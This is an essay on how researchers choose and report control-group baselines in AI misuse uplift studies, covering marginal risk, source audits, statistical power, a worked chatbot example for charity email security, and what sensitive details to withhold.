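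A developer could partly answer this objection by testing the rival's model, particularly if anyone can download it. The developer would learn a good deal about the model's capabilities, but not how people choose between models, which determines whether weaker safeguards make a difference.

Suppose 100 people would try to misuse a model. Thirty would use a rival's unprotected model, 50 would try only the best-known one, and the rest would give up. If the best-known model's developer removes its safeguards because the rival has none, the number of people who get help rises from 30 to 80. This adds to the risk even if the two models are equally capable. Williams and colleagues explain that people might not switch because they may not know the other model can help, or may find it harder to run. Someone might also use two models together, each for what it does best, in which case a second unprotected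 model adds to the risk even from people who already have the first.

The argument for a moving baseline also applies only to deliberate misuse, where a determined person can switch to another model. If a model gives bad health advice by accident, the harm grows with the number of people who use it, whatever competitors have released.

Under a competitor clause, an AI developer may relax its safeguards when a rival's are weaker. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival is meant to prevent a race to the bottom. It would limit how far OpenAI's standards could fall, but the limit would still depend on the least careful developer. European transport regulators use a baseline that also moves, but towards safety. Under a principle known as GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art, so the minimum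 standard rises as existing systems become safer.

Common rules would remove much of the pressure to copy competitors with weaker safeguards. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide capability thresholds that no one could cross without evidence of adequate safeguards. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that one aim is to keep developers who put safety first from losing out commercially. OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Perplexity might help to compare models, but it doesn't measure how much people gain from them, so it can't replace a comparison with people who have no AI.

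Alaga and Chen recommend that developers be ready to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. To know when that is, someone has to keep measuring the total gain over a pre-AI baseline, but control contamination is making this harder. In the five-model example, suppose that AI summaries and AI-written pages give the internet-only group a fifth of the 20-point gain. Its success rate rises from 10% to 14%, and a study that treats this group as having no AI finds a gain of 16 points instead of 20. As more AI reaches the ordinary web, the control group improves with each generation of models, so the baseline gradually rises.

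## How to choose and report a baseline

Researchers can choose a baseline deliberately and describe it well enough for others to interpret the result, even though they can't stop the web from changing. Most of this work comes before the first participant starts.

### From the decision to the analysis plan

Choosing a baseline starts with the decision the study is meant to inform. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that people often confuse two questions: how well people do a task with AI now, and how well they would do it a few years after a model's release, once they are better at using it. A study can answer the first with participants of ordinary skill, but the second requires people who have practised with models, and even then the answer is partly a forecast. It helps to write down in advance which results would lead to which decision.

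The next step is to describe the actor, the person whose performance matters for that decision. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues that the meaning of uplift should follow from an explicit risk model. The description should cover what the person knows, how much time and money they have, which tools they use and whom they can ask. The word "novice" does not specify most of this. Gupta and colleagues set a lower and an upper limit on knowledge by requiring their chemistry participants to have passed at least one college-level course in the subject but not to have completed a major or minor in it.

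Researchers then need to find out what is already public. A specialist can establish which solutions exist, but the search also needs people like the participants, because only they can show which solutions the control group is likely to find. Each searcher should work alone under a time limit and record every useful source, where it was, which search terms led to it and how long it took to find. Someone should also follow the best source from start to finish, because a page that looks complete may leave out a step. If 30% of people can find a source, there is only about a 3% chance that ten searchers will all miss it. The searchers can't take part in the study itself. The team should repeat the search at the end of the study in case someone has published a better guide.

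This audit helps researchers choose the control group. If nearly everyone finds a complete solution within minutes, an internet-only control and a supplied-solution control will probably give similar results, so one is enough. If the specialist finds it but almost nobody else does, the two controls will probably give very different results, and the researchers have to decide which one matches the actor.

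A pilot then gives a rough estimate of how often the control group succeeds. If 7 of 20 people succeed, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 18% to 57%. That is still enough to reveal a task that is far too easy or too hard. Researchers can then choose another task or score partial progress, but they shouldn't take away resources that the actor would have. One practitioner suggested to Paskov and colleagues that AI agents could try out a study's protocol first. Agents may expose a broken task cheaply, but they can't show how often people succeed.

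The last step before recruitment is to fix the effect measure and the analysis. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers register their plan publicly, state the smallest gain that would matter in practice, and report any departures from it. The main analysis should count all participants in their assigned group, whether or not they followed the rules. The paper's significance threshold of 0.005 would require about 1.7 times as many participants as the usual 0.05 for the same statistical power.

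Gupta and colleagues fixed their decision rule in advance. A model gave "material uplift" if at least one score rose by 10% or more of its scale and the rise was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Both conditions had to hold both for people who planned with the model from scratch and for those who used it to revise a draft. Of the four threat types, only the radiological one met the rule. Amazon then changed the model's training and content filters, and in a repeat test the model no longer exceeded the limits.

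A rule fixed in advance stops a developer from moving the threshold after seeing the result, but this one could easily miss a real danger. It can't detect a model that helps only people who start from scratch, and in at least one domain the two comparisons showed significant changes in opposite directions. Because of chance, even if the true rise on a score were exactly 10% in both comparisons, both estimates would reach 10% at most about half the time.

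### Which comparison serves which decision

| Decision | Control group has | Treatment group has |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to release a model | The web and the models people already use | The same, plus the new model |
| Whether to remove a safeguard | The web and the model with the safeguard | The web and the model without it |
| Whether to restrict a publication | Whatever would remain available after the restriction | The same, plus the publication |
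| How total risk has changed since a fixed year | The tools of that year | Today's tools, including AI |

A release decision may need more than one comparison. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's framework that reserves its critical threshold for models that would "uniquely enable" a threat. Testing this requires a control group with access to the other models already available. The framework's high and moderate thresholds depend on the amount of uplift, which may be better measured against a control group without AI.

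A study meant to inform a decision about a safeguard needs to give both groups the model, one with the safeguard and one without it. Suppose 20% of people succeed with the web alone, 25% with the protected model and 45% with the unprotected one. Removing the safeguard adds 20 percentage points, but comparing the unprotected model with the web alone would give a gain of 25. Participants with the protected model also need enough time and motivation to keep trying after a refusal. If they give up sooner than the actor would, the safeguard will look more effective than it is.

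When the decision is about a publication, its value may depend on whether its readers have a model. Suppose a paper raises the success rate from 5% to 15% for people without a model, and from 20% to 50% for people with one. A study without models would find the 10-point gain and miss the 30-point gain. Measuring both gains takes four groups, one for each combination of access to the paper and access to a model. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, testing whether two such gains differ takes about four times as many participants as testing a single main effect. Researchers would have to replace dangerous material with a harmless stand-in.

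A study can't fully recreate the web of an earlier year, and success rates are only part of total risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses historical frequencies, case studies and expert advice to estimate the risk without language models, then estimates how much the models add. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does the same for cyberattacks, comparing a world where AI makes no significant difference with one where every attacker uses it fully. An uplift study can supply some of the numbers for such a risk model, particularly if researchers repeat the same tasks over the years with control groups that have no AI.

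Total risk also needs a fixed limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites the UK nuclear industry, where a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. These limits don't depend on how dangerous other plants are. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, and many increasingly rely on marginal risk.

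### When several control groups are worth their cost

Each extra control group leaves fewer people in the others. The table assumes 300 participants split equally among the groups and a success rate of about 50%.

| Groups, including the treatment group | People per group | Margin of error for a difference | Gain with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 150 | ±11 points | 16 points |
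| 3 | 100 | ±14 points | 20 points |
| 4 | 75 | ±16 points | 23 points |

A second control group is worth this loss if its result could change the decision. For example, a developer might have to meet one threshold whose baseline excludes AI and another whose baseline includes competitors' models. A second group is also worthwhile when people disagree about the right baseline and the audit suggests that the choice matters. A third is harder to justify unless the study is large, because the three comparisons may be too imprecise to support a conclusion. Researchers should also state in advance which comparison is the main one.

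Some designs enlarge the control group without recruiting more people, by including work that participants did before they had the model. Gupta and colleagues also counted the first-day plans of people who later used the model, which gave them 85 to 92 controls for each type of threat, compared with 35 to 49 people who had the model from the start. Doubling the number of controls this way narrows the margin of error by about 13%.

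### An example with forged email

Suppose a network of small charities wants to stop criminals from sending messages that appear to come from its members. A charity can block most such messages by changing a few settings for its domain name, the part of an email address after the @ sign. The charities' email provider has published a guide to doing this. The network can send everyone the guide for free and is deciding whether to pay for a chatbot as well. It will pay if the chatbot raises the share of people who get the settings right by at least 10 percentage points. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

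The actors are volunteers without technical training who look after a charity's email. They have one evening, a web browser and nobody to help them. The researchers ask a specialist and ten such volunteers to spend 30 minutes each searching for solutions.

| Source | Volunteers who found it | Median time to find it | Enough on its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider's guide | 4 of 10 | 14 minutes | Yes |
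| Domain seller's help page | 7 of 10 | 6 minutes | No, it shows where the settings are but not what to enter |
| Government advice on forged email | 5 of 10 | 9 minutes | No, it explains the settings only in general terms |
| Another charity's video | 2 of 10 | 11 minutes | No, it shows an old version of the settings page |

The specialist finds the guide almost at once and confirms on a test domain that it works. Most volunteers don't find it, so if the baseline were web search alone, the chatbot's measured uplift would include help that the free guide could provide. The network will send out the guide regardless of what it decides about the chatbot. Both groups therefore get the guide and web access, and only the treatment group gets the chatbot. AI summaries stay on in the search results because volunteers would see them at home.

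In a pilot, 11 of 20 people with the guide succeed, which leaves room for improvement. The researchers consider adding a group with web access only, but its result couldn't change the decision. Without it, their 480 participants form two groups of 240 instead of three of 160, and the smallest gain they have an 80% chance of detecting falls from about 15 percentage points to about 12.

They register the plan before assigning participants. A participant succeeds if, within 90 minutes, a test domain blocks forged messages and still delivers real ones. The main result is the difference in success rates. The network will pay if the difference is at least 10 percentage points and its 95% confidence interval lies above zero.

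In the study, 180 of the 240 people with the chatbot succeed, compared with 144 of the 240 without it. The report could follow the template in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*: "Among charity volunteers without technical training, assignment to a chatbot raised the share who protected a test email domain within 90 minutes by 15 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 23), from 60% with the provider's guide and web search with AI summaries to 75%. Other tasks, email providers and chatbots would need separate tests."

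The result meets the rule, so the network pays, although the true gain could be below 10 points. If the report said only that the chatbot "raised success by 15 points", many readers would assume the other volunteers had to find the solution themselves.

### What STREAM asks researchers to report

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, published in August 2025, has 28 criteria, which cover benchmarks. For uplift studies, it offers preliminary guidance based on interviews with people who have run them and points researchers to existing clinical trial standards. The last column of the table lists what a study of a task with a public solution should add.

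| Part of the study | What the guidance asks for | Worth adding |
|---|---|---|
| Task | How researchers chose and designed it, why they chose the measures, whether experts advised them | Results of the source audit |
| Participants | Which traits researchers wanted, how they recruited, participants' backgrounds, what the sample is large enough to show | Experience with searching |
| Groups | Steps against rule-breaking and contamination, notable cases and their likely effect | Everything the control group could use, its time limit and its success rate |
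| AI access | Models, safeguards, extra tools, training and previous AI experience | Whether search results included AI summaries |

The guidance's reporting recommendations don't explicitly cover which resources the control group could use. *STREAM (ChemBio)* covers this for people whose scores serve as a comparison for a benchmark. Reports must state at least the time limit and resources these people had. For full credit, reports must also state how researchers motivated them and how long they typically spent on a question. Uplift studies could report the same items.

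Under the standard, developers should also state which results would have changed their conclusion and whether they registered this in advance. In the standard's sample text, a developer raises its risk level if at least three of five conditions are met, one of which is a "novice uplift effect of at least 30 percentage points". The sample doesn't specify the control group, and that choice could affect whether a model meets this condition.

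Even basic counts need checking. Gupta and colleagues report 527 participants, but their group sizes add up to 531. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a diagram showing how many people joined, dropped out and entered the analysis. Such a diagram would help readers trace differences like this one.

### Shared conventions and fixed versions

Practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues proposed shared libraries of tasks, as well as standard sets of permitted tools. Several organisations could contribute tasks and split the cost of testing them. One interviewee suggested asking experts and decision-makers, before a study starts, how well its task represents the real problem and what each result would imply. For tasks with public solutions, a library could also store the source audit and the success rates of past control groups. Researchers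 would have to update both regularly because new guides appear and old ones disappear.

Interviewees also wanted developers to keep a model's version fixed throughout a study. One described a model that began refusing far more requests while the team was still planning its experiment. If a model changes for everyone at once, the comparison between groups may still be sound, but it measures the effect of a changing product. The same problem arises when the control group's search engine changes. Researchers usually can't freeze a search engine, but they can record the dates and settings and save examples of the results pages.

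### What to withhold

A source audit for a dangerous task is dangerous because it lists the most useful material and explains how to find it. Researchers studying misuse should keep that list private, along with the search terms, the detailed task, the marking scheme and the participants' work. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends giving sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publishing a statement from it. That body could confirm that the audit took place and that the control group had access to the sources the actor would have.

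There is rarely a security reason to hide the control group's working conditions. Hong and colleagues list the kinds of website their controls could and couldn't use, the session times, and the laptop and phone models. These details help readers interpret the result and are of no use to an attacker. Success rates are usually safe to publish too.

Whether to publish a summary of the audit is harder to decide. If researchers report that six of ten searchers found a complete method within an hour, readers learn a lot about the baseline, but an attacker also learns that the search is worthwhile. Researchers could share this figure only with the independent body and publish only whether the control group received a solution or had to look for one.

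### Does a standard baseline fit any real decision?

Paskov and colleagues warn that task libraries could lead researchers to settle on what is measurable instead of what is meaningful. Standardising control groups could have the same effect. If every study used the same internet-only group, the results would be easier to compare, but the charity network would still not know whether a chatbot adds anything to a free guide.

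That is a good reason not to replace the control a decision requires with a standard one, but a study can include both. With 300 participants, researchers could put 120 in the treatment group, 120 in the control group for the decision and 60 in a standard internet-only group. The margin of error for the main comparison would grow from about 11 points to about 13. The standard group would show how hard the task is for people with ordinary web access. Comparable estimates of uplift also require matching treatment conditions, so the charity study would need another group with the chatbot but no guide. If a study is too small for extra groups, the comparison that serves the decision should come first.

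A standard control group also needs a date and regular revision. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* expresses the hope that its guidelines will develop as a set of open-science guidelines for journals did. A committee proposed those in 2015, and others substantially updated them in 2025. Standard control groups need revision sooner than that, because AI summaries became a normal part of web search in far less than ten years.
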